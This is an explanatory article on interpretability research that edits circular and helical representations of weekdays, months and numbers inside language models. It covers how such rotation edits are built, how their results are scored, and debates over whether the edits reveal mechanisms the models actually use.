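# Rotation and phase-shift interventions on periodic representations of dates and numbers in language models

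## What are these circles and helices, and what does it mean to rotate one?

In several language models, the lists of numbers that represent the seven days of the week form a circle in calendar order when plotted in the right way, and so do those for the twelve months. Numbers are represented by several circles with different periods, plus a straight line. A rotation or phase-shift intervention changes a position on a circle while the model is running. For example, a researcher might stop the model partway through "two days from Monday is", move the point from Monday's place on the circle to Thursday's, and let the run continue. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday, the position on the circle helps determine the answer. If the answer is still Wednesday, the circle may be only a pattern in a plot, or the model may also hold the day somewhere else.

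This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts. Calendar questions and sums suit it well because researchers can calculate in advance what the answer should be after each edit.

### The parts of a model that the edits touch

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words, and models differ in how they split it. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Experiments on days and numbers are much simpler when each day or number is a single token, because there is only one place to edit. All seven weekday names are single tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two of the open models that researchers study most. GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token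 for every whole number from 0 to 361.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in GPT-J, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information gathered at each position. Both add their output to the list rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total at a token position the residual stream. An activation is the value of that total after a given layer. An edit made after layer 5 therefore remains in the input to layer 6 and all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

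After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Given the prompt "two days from Monday is", a model that answers correctly gives "Wednesday" the highest logit.

An activation can contain 4,096 numbers, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations for weekdays or months along two of these directions often produces a ring. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) calculates each day's angle from the top two components of its average activation. PCA doesn't use labels, so if the days appear in calendar order, that order was already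 present in the activations.

To fit a linear probe, a researcher collects activations with known labels, then fits weights so that a weighted sum of each activation's numbers predicts its label. A circular probe uses two weighted sums, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) fitted their circular probe on the top five principal components instead of the full activation. With only a few dozen prompts, a probe fitted on thousands of numbers could match chance patterns in the sample.

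A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so researchers also need a causal test. The standard one is activation patching. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same place. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. The two prompts share their language, grammar and topic, so none of those can explain the change. Mean ablation is less targeted. It replaces an activation, or part of one, with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to this prompt.

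In most of the circle experiments, the researcher computes the new activation, or the part being replaced, from a formula instead of copying it from a real run, as ordinary patching does.

### Weekdays and months

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and let T be the period, the number of steps in a full turn. Day n then has the position

circle(n) = [cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)]

with T = 7. For months T = 12. The angle 2πn/T is the phase of n. In degrees it is 360n/T, so one day is a step of about 51.4° and one month a step of exactly 30°. Both coordinates are necessary. Tuesday and Sunday sit one step either side of Monday and have the same cosine, 0.623, and only the sign of the sine separates them.

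Real activations follow the formula loosely. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports angles from about 44° to 60° between the average activations of neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B.

To turn a point through an angle θ, multiply its two coordinates by the rotation matrix:

```
R(θ) = | cos θ   −sin θ |
       | sin θ    cos θ |
```

Rotating by θ = 2πk/T takes circle(n) to circle(n + k) for every n. The edit is attractive because the same matrix shifts any day of the week forward by three days.

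In the prompt "two days from Monday is", Monday is the start, two is the offset, and the answer is Wednesday. Monday's position is (1, 0). Three steps come to 154.3°, whose cosine is −0.901 and whose sine is 0.434, so the matrix sends (1, 0) to (−0.901, 0.434), which is Thursday's position. The edit doesn't change the words "two days from". If later layers treat the edited point as the start, they should add two days to Thursday and give Saturday. A model that merely repeated the inserted day would answer Thursday and fail the test.

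The circle also handles wrap-around, when start plus offset passes the end of the cycle. With January as month 1 and 30° per month, November has a phase of 330°. Three months add 90°, which makes 420°. That is the same direction as 60°, the phase of February. On a straight line the sum would be 14, and the model would still have to subtract 12 to get February.

### Numbers on a generalised helix

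One circle cannot hold the whole numbers, because they do not repeat. On a circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 37 share a single point. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a code that combines several circles with a line, and called it a generalised helix:

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

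Here h(a) is the model's activation for the number a. B(a) is a list of nine values computed from a alone: the number itself, then a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in the activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found C by linear regression on recorded activations, after reducing these to 100 principal components. The two columns for each period form a Fourier feature, a pair of directions that carry the cosine and sine of the number for that period. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary corkscrew, which circles as it climbs.

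The choice of periods came partly from data. GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 had strong periodic components at 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark were more cautious about slow components, and chose 100 because it is large and because people write numbers in base ten. The T = 10 circle tracks the last digit, and T = 2 separates odd from even. (The T = 2 "circle" is only two points, because the sine of πa is zero for every whole number a.) T = 100 gives a rough position within the hundred. Each step moves only 3.6° around it, so 37 and 38 are nearly at the same point. The circles with shorter periods separate 37 from 38 easily but put 37 and 47 at the same point.

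Now change 37 into 43. The difference is six steps, and six steps make a different turn on each circle:

| Period T | Angle per step | Phase of 37 | Phase of 43 | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | 72° |
| 10 | 36° | 252° | 108° | 216° |
| 100 | 3.6° | 133.2° | 154.8° | 21.6° |

For T = 5, six steps turn the point 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. For T = 2, they make three full turns and bring the point back to where it started, since 37 and 43 are both odd. The first entry of B(a) also has to rise from 37 to 43, which requires a shift along the line rather than a rotation.

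Suppose a researcher rotates only the T = 10 circle, by 216°. That circle now holds the position of numbers ending in 3, while the T = 5 circle still holds the position of numbers ending in 2 or 7. No whole number satisfies both, so the edited activation is not the code for 43 or any other whole number.

The output after an edit depends on how later layers weigh the circles against each other, which a toy calculation can illustrate. For each candidate from 0 to 99, the score is the equally weighted sum, over the four circles, of the cosine of the gap between the candidate's phase and the edited phase. A perfect match scores 4. After the T = 10 edit, the original number, 37, scores 2.19, the target, 43, scores 3.24, and 33 scores 3.28. 33 wins because it ends in 3 and is closer to 37 than 43 is on the T = 100 circle. Turning the T = 5 circle as well makes the circles agree on the last digit,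 but 33 still beats 43, by 3.97 to 3.93. Turning the T = 100 circle alone favours 47. GPT-J does not weigh the circles equally (in the fitted helix the Fourier features get larger as the period gets longer), so these scores don't predict what a real model would output. But they show that after an edit to a single period, no number matches all four circles, so missing the target is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the edited circle.

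### Three different edits called rotation

Researchers use "rotation" loosely to name or describe at least three operations, which test different things.

The literal version rotates the existing point. It takes the activation's two coordinates in the plane of the circle, measured from the circle's centre, multiplies them by R(θ), and adds the difference between the new and old coordinates to the activation. This preserves the point's distance from the centre and changes nothing outside the plane. If Monday was a few degrees from its ideal position in the original prompt, the rotated point is off by the same few degrees.

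Two recent methods come close to this. Gupta and colleagues add the vector from the average activation for the prompt's own day to a chosen point on the ring, which preserves the details of the particular sentence. Their ring passes through the measured averages, which are unevenly spaced, so a one-day move is not always a turn of 51.4°. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) edit the number circles. For each period, they replace the existing point's phase with that of the target number and multiply the point's distance from the centre by ten.

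Another approach is to overwrite. Engels and colleagues throw away the existing point and write in the ideal point for a different day, then mean-ablate the rest of the activation. With x̄ for the average activation over all prompts, W for the projection onto the top five principal components, P for the circular probe and P⁺ for its pseudoinverse (the nearest thing to running the probe backwards), the new activation is

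x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(n′) − PWx̄)

where n′ is the new day. Only the label n′ enters, and no second run of the model is necessary. The ablation has a purpose. A model may keep backup copies of the day outside the circle, and these could pull the answer back towards Monday. After the edit, the activation on the weekday's token is that of an average prompt with one day's position written into it. The offset survives because "two" has a token of its own.

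Kantamneni and Tegmark replace the whole activation on the number's token with a fitted helix vector. To turn 37 + b into 43 + b, they would run the first sum and replace the activation on 37 with C·B(43). This method doesn't specify a rotation angle. It changes all four circles and the line at once, and removes anything in the original activation that the nine values in B don't capture.

Success therefore means something different for each intervention. If overwriting works, a point on the circle is enough to set the day against a neutral background, but rotation might still fail when the background encodes Monday. The circle may matter even if rotation fails, because there may be a backup copy of the day elsewhere in the activation. A successful helix swap is evidence for the helical code as a whole, but it doesn't show how much each period contributes.

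### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers first found these circles in much smaller networks. In 2022 and 2023, several groups trained small transformers, the type of network that language models also use, on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Clock faces work this way, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained one on addition modulo 53 and tracked the vectors it learned for the numbers. While the network had only memorised its training examples, PCA showed no structure. A circle appeared when the network began to answer unseen sums perfectly. They noted that a PCA projection can miss structure that is present in the vectors.

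Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out what a one-layer transformer did with its circles. Theirs added modulo 113 and used five of them, each with its own frequency w. The method rests on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

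The right-hand sides are what the rotation matrix R(wb) produces from the point for a, so adding b rotates a's point by b's angle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds numbers as lengths along a line. To read out the answer, the network gives each candidate c a logit built from cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c equals a + b up to a multiple of 113. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one. When the network sums over all five, the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved the network's performance.

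This procedure is now called the Clock algorithm, a name introduced by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They also found a Pizza algorithm in a network with constant attention. That network averages the points for a and b instead of adding their angles, and gets the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined both kinds of network and found equivalent representations, close to the Pizza description. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

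Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds by the Clock algorithm, so the question of which algorithm a model uses also applies beyond toy networks. Editing the starting day in a calendar question cannot answer this alone, because any procedure that adds correctly gets Saturday from Thursday and an offset of two. The model could be rotating a circle, averaging two points or first converting the day to an ordinary number.

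## How do researchers decide whether an edit worked?

For every edit to a weekday, month or number, researchers predict an answer, and the obvious test is whether the model now gives it. Many studies also report how much the edit changed the scores of the candidate answers. An edit can raise Saturday's score a lot without making Saturday the model's answer, so it can fail the first test but count as a success by the second.

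### Scoring an edited run

In a hypothetical example, an edit is meant to change the model's answer from Wednesday to Saturday. It lowers the logit for "Wednesday" from 12 to 10 and raises the logit for "Saturday" from 8 to 9. Wednesday's lead shrinks from 4 to 1, so the logit difference improves by 3, but the model still outputs Wednesday.

Studies define the logit difference in different ways, and the meaning of its sign varies. Engels and colleagues subtract the predicted answer's logit from the original answer's after the edit. A negative result means the predicted answer has overtaken the original, so the invented edit, which scores +1, has failed. Kantamneni and Tegmark measure how much the edit raises the logit of the answer it should produce. The invented edit also scores +1 on this measure, but here a positive score means progress. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the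 Subspace You Are Looking for?*, divide the fall in the difference by its starting value, which gives 3/4, or 75%, for the invented edit. On their scale, the new answer overtakes the old one at 100%.

These measures can mislead. If an edit raised every logit by 1, Kantamneni and Tegmark's score would go up although no probability had changed. The logit difference between two answers ignores all other answers. If Friday's logit had been 11 after the invented edit, the model would have answered Friday, but the logit difference would have been the same. Averages also don't show how an effect is spread across runs. Nine runs that improve by 1 and one that improves by 21 have the same mean as ten runs that improve by 3.

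The exact-shift rate is a stricter measure: the share of edited runs in which the top answer is exactly the one the edit should produce. The invented run adds nothing to it. A miss by one day counts the same as no effect at all. The rate also depends on which prompts the researchers count. Mistral 7B answers only 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly without any edit, and there is little reason to expect it to do better after one. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoid this problem by patching only sums that the model gets right, so their results describe only those sums.

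Interchange intervention accuracy is similar, but the patch comes from a second real run and the prediction comes from a proposed algorithm. Feucht and colleagues give the example of taking the part of the activation that should hold the starting month from "six months after October" and putting it into "two months after April". If the algorithm is right, the model should answer December, two months after October. The accuracy is the share of such patches that produce the predicted output. It can't distinguish between two algorithms that make the same predictions, and its chance level varies. When both prompts have the same starting month, the predicted output doesn't change, so a patch with no effect counts as correct.

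Feucht and colleagues also plot output distributions averaged over prompts. For each target, they steer every prompt in a task towards it and average the resulting probabilities. If the steering works, the highest probabilities form a diagonal. But an average probability of 40% on the target could mean that four prompts in ten switched completely, or that every prompt moved part of the way. The plot also doesn't show how strong the intervention had to be. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get their diagonals, and they suggest that the circles alone may not fully override later computation.

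Soft and strict measures can disagree widely. Makelov and colleagues edited GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, as it chose between two names. One edit removed 46.7% of the logit difference on average but changed only 4.2% of the answers. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider 4.2% a failure. They note that lowering the probability of the original name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about 50% of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the fractional measure because several parts of a model often contribute to the same behavior. Editing one part that shifts the balance by half may not change the answer, but editing three such parts would. Both points are reasonable, which is a good reason to report both kinds of measure.

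### What to compare a score with

Researchers judge the size of an edit's effect against a ceiling, usually the effect of full-layer patching, which replaces the whole activation at the edited token and layer with the one from a real run on the target day or number. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition experiment on GPT-J, full-layer patching raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21 at its best layer, or about 86% of the full effect.

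The ceiling set by full-layer patching also helps to explain why edits fail. In Mistral 7B, edits to the weekday's token stop working after about layer 17, because by then the model has copied the day to the last token. Full-layer patching fails there too, so researchers can't tell from a failed circle edit at layer 20 whether the model uses the circle.

The full patch is a practical ceiling, but an edit can exceed it. When the task was to find the remainder after dividing by 2, the full patch scored 0.98 and the helix scored 1.11, or 113% of the full patch. An activation built from a formula can do better than a real one, which may contain signals that oppose the intended effect. Both effects in this example are small, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

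Other comparisons test whether the proposed shape matters. A helix with four periods uses nine values, so Kantamneni and Tegmark compared it with the first nine principal components of the real activation, which scored 6.13 on addition. They also fitted a polynomial with nine terms, from a to a⁹, which scored 3.09. If any flexible formula with nine terms were enough, the polynomial should have scored closer to the helix. On integer division by 5, the two tied at 4.55, so that experiment gives no reason to prefer the helix.

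Shuffling the labels tests whether the fitting procedure would find a helix in any data. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in a random order, it had no causal effect. This control matters even more for weekdays. The helix has nine coefficients to fit 100 numbers along each principal component, so it can't match a random order well. The circular probe of Engels and colleagues has five weights per coordinate to fit only seven days, so it could place the days on a circle fairly accurately even in a scrambled order. A good fit for weekdays is therefore weak evidence by itself.

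Researchers can check for memorisation by holding some values out of the fit. If they fit the helix without 43 and the formula's point for 43 still works, the formula has captured a pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that holding out values made no meaningful difference. Days of the week leave much less to hold out because there are only seven.

Finally, researchers compare their chosen directions with random ones. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports that projections onto learned two-dimensional subspaces had effects 24 to 319 times as large as projections onto random ones. This test is easy to pass because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, a random subspace matches the learned one in number of dimensions but not in how much of the activation it carries. A random plane in GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions would carry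 about 0.05% of the activation's squared length, so almost any plane in which activations vary a lot would beat it. A random plane that carries as much of the activation as the learned one would be a better comparison.

### Sufficient and necessary

Part of an activation is sufficient if it produces the new answer by itself, and necessary if removing it destroys performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the helix is sufficient by inserting helix vectors. They tested whether it is necessary by removing the helix's directions from the number's activation, which hurt performance roughly as much as removing the whole activation.

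An edit to a subspace can control a model's answers even when the model hardly needs that subspace for the task. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, looked for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to 11, so 1 carries over to the tens. They trained a two-dimensional subspace so that swapping in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, would change the answer from 91 to 81. The trained edit gave strong control over the answers. But when they removed the subspace, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and 99.12% on average after removing random planes.

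The drop in performance after removing part of a model doesn't conclusively show whether the model uses that part. The drop may be small because other parts compensate for the loss, or large because the removal leaves an activation unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

Engels and colleagues mean-ablate everything outside the circle. This makes it easier to show that the circle is sufficient, because no backup copy of the day is left to counteract the edit. In one comparison, they instead replaced all five top principal components with those from a real run and left everything else in place. This usually had a weaker effect than editing the circle, even though the circle lies within those five components and so can't contain more information about the day than they do. The ablation is the most likely explanation for the difference.

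### Edits that work through an unused pathway

Part of an activation can control an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

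Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit would have given the same output, but this patch leaves the third unit unchanged. It uses the first unit, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally 0 but can affect the output.

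Their edit to GPT-2 Small, which scored 46.7%, appears to work this way. They found the direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace until swapping its contents between two runs produces the predicted output. The direction lay in the 3,072-dimensional hidden layer of an MLP, where at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. When they removed the ineffective part of the direction, the score fell to 13.5%. Replacing the entire MLP activation scored −8%, slightly worse than no edit, although it should have worked if the MLP normally carried the information.

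Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They applied the same removal test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the correct direction, and it failed too. Part of that direction also lies where it can't affect the output, and when that part is removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They argue that real activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful description may include some of that variation. They also criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. They say a subspace needs to be trained on many examples and tested on different ones.

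The reply shows that the removal test is unreliable. The toy network still shows that the right output can come from a route the model doesn't normally use, and the comparison with the full MLP is harder to dismiss than the removal test. Makelov and colleagues also argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this problem. Researchers make the main calendar and number edits there. A direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in the residual stream changed 74.8% of answers, and further experiments on the model's attention heads supported it.

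### When the method can fit anything

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher can pass an activation through a reversible function, called an alignment map, replace some of the resulting values with those from another run, and convert everything back. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any algorithm fits almost any network perfectly. The map itself can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

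They also trained such maps, and with a flexible nonlinear map, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of choosing between two names. Linear maps came close to that only in the fully trained model. The proof shows that a perfect map exists but doesn't show that it will work on new cases, and the trained maps did badly when the test prompts used names absent from training.

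The theorem doesn't apply to the circle edits. A circle is curved, but it lies in a plane, and the probe that finds the plane is linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) therefore classifies the circles of Engels and colleagues as multidimensional linear features.

Linear maps can mislead researchers too. The carry experiment used one, a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates. With the same kind of map, Sutter and colleagues made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the small model Pythia 1B preferred a singular or plural verb, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". The model had no such rule, but training had linked a direction that separates men from women to another that changes the verb.

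This risk is greatest for subspaces trained to change the output, because training favors any direction that does so, whether or not the model normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues' objection applies directly to these subspaces, as does Wu and colleagues' demand for separate test examples. The risk is lower for a circle fitted from labels, because the probe is trained without the model's answers and so can't select a direction for its effect on them. A direction along which activations barely vary in normal runs also doesn't help predict the day, and is unlikely to appear among the top five principal components. The circle's plane could still affect the answer by coincidence, and replacing the rest of the activation with its average or enlarging the circle tenfold could activate a pathway that normal prompts don't.

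Feucht and colleagues use both kinds of edit on calendar questions. Their trained subspaces are linear, but those for weekdays and months have eight dimensions, which gives training more room to find a shortcut than a plane would. For subspaces of this kind, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) counts only how much better the trained subspace does than a random one, and tests whether a subspace trained on one type of problem also works on another.

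## Does moving a weekday or month round its circle move the answer?

Engels and colleagues (posted 2024, published at ICLR 2025) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calendar questions and, inside the models, replaced the circle position of the starting weekday or month with that of a different one. In the early layers, this shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. As far as they know, nobody had previously found a circle that represents a concept and affects a language model's output.

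### The two tasks

The weekday prompts follow the pattern "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and offsets of one to seven days give 49 prompts. The month prompts follow the pattern "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Twelve starting months and twelve offsets give 144 prompts. Engels and colleagues took the day or month with the highest logit as the model's answer and ignored all other tokens.

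| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekday prompts and 12 month prompts right, so GPT-2 can't do either task. Yet its activations contain clear circles for both weekdays and months. So a circle in a plot doesn't mean the model can use it for calendar arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues note that such shapes can also arise from statistical regularities in the training text.

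The wording also matters. Mistral and Llama did very badly when the same kind of problem appeared as plain modular addition, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

An appendix lists the prompts each model got wrong, and the two models fail in different ways. Mistral gets every weekday prompt right when the offset is one or two days, but gets all seven wrong when the offset is seven days, even though the answer is then the starting day. Of its 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 are one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers are one month too early.

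Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers are all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. When asked which day falls one to six days after Thursday, it always answers Tuesday, which is correct only for five days. Its only mistake on months is answering January instead of February when asked which month is nine months after May.

### Building the edited activation

The edit changes the activation on the token for the starting weekday or month at one layer, and the circular probe uses only the top five principal components of that activation. The circle is visible in the top two components in many layers, but not all. Some of the other structure in the activation comes from the offset. "Two" comes before "Monday" in the prompt, so the activation on "Monday" can also carry information about the offset.

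Engels and colleagues fit the probe by least squares. Let W be the 5 × 4,096 matrix that produces the five components, and P the 2 × 5 matrix of probe weights. They choose P to minimise

Σ ‖PWx − circle(n)‖²

where the sum runs over the prompts, x is a prompt's activation and n is its start.

The paper prints the formula for writing in a new start n′ as

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(n′) − x̄)

This formula can't be right as printed, because circle(n′) has two numbers and the average activation x̄ has 4,096. The x̄ inside the brackets should be PWx̄, the average projected into the circle's plane, as in the version given earlier.

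Applying the probe to the new activation confirms that the corrected formula works:

PWx* = PWx̄ + PWWᵀP⁺(circle(n′) − PWx̄) = circle(n′)

The matrices in the middle cancel because WWᵀ is an identity matrix, and so is PP⁺ when the two rows of P are linearly independent. The probe's output is therefore exactly the ideal point for the new day. The correction is probably small in practice. Every starting day appears equally often, and the seven ideal points average to the centre of the circle, so a well-fitted probe should map x̄ close to the centre.

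Suppose one prompt is about two days from Monday and another is about two days from Friday, and the edit changes both starting days to Thursday. The starting day's token then has the same activation in both runs. The only remaining information about Monday or Friday is what the last token, "is", received from the starting day's token before the edited layer. For an early edit, that should be very little.

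Engels and colleagues tested every prompt with every other start, which gives 49 × 6 = 294 patches for weekdays and 144 × 11 = 1,584 for months at each layer. (The paper says the six or eleven other values are of the offset, but the edit replaces the start, so this is presumably a slip.) In early layers, many of these runs must be nearly identical, because seven offsets and seven new starts make only 49 distinct combinations for weekdays. The 294 scores differ mainly in the original answer used for comparison. The paper's error bars treat all 294 as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

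### The effect in early layers

The score is the logit difference described earlier, which is negative when the new answer has overtaken the original one.

Engels and colleagues compared the circle edit with four alternatives: no edit, a full-layer patch, a patch of the five principal components, and mean ablation of the whole activation. Mean ablation is a useful baseline because its average score should be close to zero. It replaces the start's activation with the average, so an early-layer run hardly depends on the original start. Every pair of starts also appears in both orders, such as Monday to Thursday and Thursday to Monday, so the differences should cancel.

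Patching a full early layer is much like typing a different day into the prompt. The circle edit, which sets two coordinates and replaces the rest of the activation with an average, has almost the same effect in the early layers of both models, on both tasks. The average still contains whatever the seven days have in common, including the fact that the word is a weekday, but it can't favour Thursday over Monday because it is the same for every starting day.

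At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle edit gave an average logit difference of −2.58 for weekdays. A difference of that size makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original.

The evidence is weaker for months. Engels and colleagues conclude that the circle helps determine the answer "especially for Weekdays", but don't explain the difference. The difference is surprising at first because both models are much better at the month task. One possible reason is that months are closer together on the circle. With a radius of 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and neighbouring days 0.87, so an error of the same size is more likely to lead to the wrong month. The ablation may also remove other information that helps the model tell months apart.

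### Why the effect fades halfway through

In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, the circle edit and the full-layer patch lose their effect at around layers 15 to 17, as the model copies the starting weekday or month to the last token.

Engels and colleagues traced this route with a separate patching experiment on 40 pairs of prompts. Half the pairs had the same start and different offsets, and the other half had the same offset and different starts. For each pair, they copied the output of one attention layer or MLP at one token from the first run into the second, and measured how much of the logit difference between the runs this restored.

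The results suggest that MLPs first process the start and the offset at their own tokens. A few attention heads then copy the information to the last token, where MLPs process it further. The plots set negative effects to zero, so they don't show any parts of the model that worked against the new answer. According to the paper, there were few of these.

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found a similar fall-off in three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the same kinds of prompt. To change January into February, they took the difference between the average activations for the two months and added it to the activation at January's token. They scored the edit by how much the new answer gained on the old one, so a positive score means success.

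Edits to the start had the largest effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and edits to the last token had the largest effect in the rest. The switch was sharp, and it also appeared on the weekday task and on a third task about clock times. Edits to the start might have raised the score of a month name directly, since the start and the answer are both months. But edits to the offset also worked in the early layers, and an offset such as "four" isn't a month, so editing it can't have this effect.

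Two-thirds of the way through a 32-layer model is about layer 21, which is later than the drop at layers 15 to 17. The two figures can be compatible because Haim and McNamee compared edits at two tokens, and the effect of editing the start can weaken for several layers before editing the other token has a larger effect. Their edit supports the account of when the model copies the start. But it moves the activation in every direction in which the two averages differ, so it doesn't test whether moving round the circle changes the answer.

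Neither experiment establishes how the MLPs on the last token use the copy. Feucht and colleagues later found evidence that Llama 3.1 8B adds the start and offset as ordinary base-ten numbers.

### Angle and radius

The patches described so far used only the ideal points, which all lie at a distance of 1 from the centre. Engels and colleagues also tried points elsewhere in the plane, at layer 5 of Mistral on the weekday task. In the corrected formula, they replaced circle(n′) with

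[r cos θ, r sin θ]

and used 21 radii, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and 100 angles, 3.6° apart. For each point they recorded which day had the highest logit. They published four maps of the results, for offsets of two, three, four and five days.

They conclude that Mistral uses the circle as a two-dimensional representation whose angle encodes the starting day. If that is right, each map should be divided into wedges that meet near the centre, one for each starting day. Moving outward within a wedge shouldn't change the answer, but moving round the centre should. Increasing the offset from two to three should leave the wedges in place and advance each one's answer by a day.

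A model that used only one of the two coordinates would produce a different map. If it used only the horizontal coordinate, for example, the map would have vertical stripes, and the model would give the same answer for Tuesday and Sunday, which have the same cosine.

A very simple mechanism could produce the wedges. Suppose later layers give each possible start d a score of

r cos(θ − θ_d)

where θ_d is that day's ideal angle. This is just a weighted sum of the point's two coordinates. The radius multiplies all seven scores by the same amount, so it changes the gaps between them but never their order. At any radius above zero, the highest score goes to the day whose angle is closest.

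The maps are therefore good evidence that Mistral reads the start from the angle, but they don't show that it adds the offset by turning the circle. They also record only the top answer, so they could miss a strong effect of the radius on the model's confidence. In this simple mechanism, doubling the radius doubles the top answer's lead over the other scores without changing the map. At a radius of zero, all seven scores are equal, so any preference must come from elsewhere in the model.

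Other evidence also suggests that the radius represents strength. When Engels and colleagues looked for circles in a different way, described below, the component with the most variation was usually an "intensity" direction, which appeared in the plots as the radius. They suggest that the whole shape is more like a cone than a flat ring, so the representation of Monday could be strong or weak at the same angle.

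Gupta and colleagues found a compatible pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how strongly a small change to an activation affects a later layer. The regions with the weakest effects ran outward from each of the seven days, like the spokes of a wheel, and the sevenfold pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. For ordinary text, Haim and McNamee report that the similarity of the model's predictions in late layers is much more closely related to the angle between two activations than to their lengths. However, they measured that angle in the full activation space, so it isn't the angle of a day on its circle.

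Most of the points in the sweep lie between two days. Engels and colleagues explored whether such positions mean anything, using phrases such as "very early on Monday".

### How often the answer is exactly right

On their conference poster, Engels and colleagues write that moving the activation along the circle "predictably changes the model's output". But the paper's main text and appendices don't report how often the answer shifts by exactly the intended amount. They report average logit differences and, for one layer of Mistral, maps of the top answers. The accuracies, such as 31 out of 49, are for runs without any edit.

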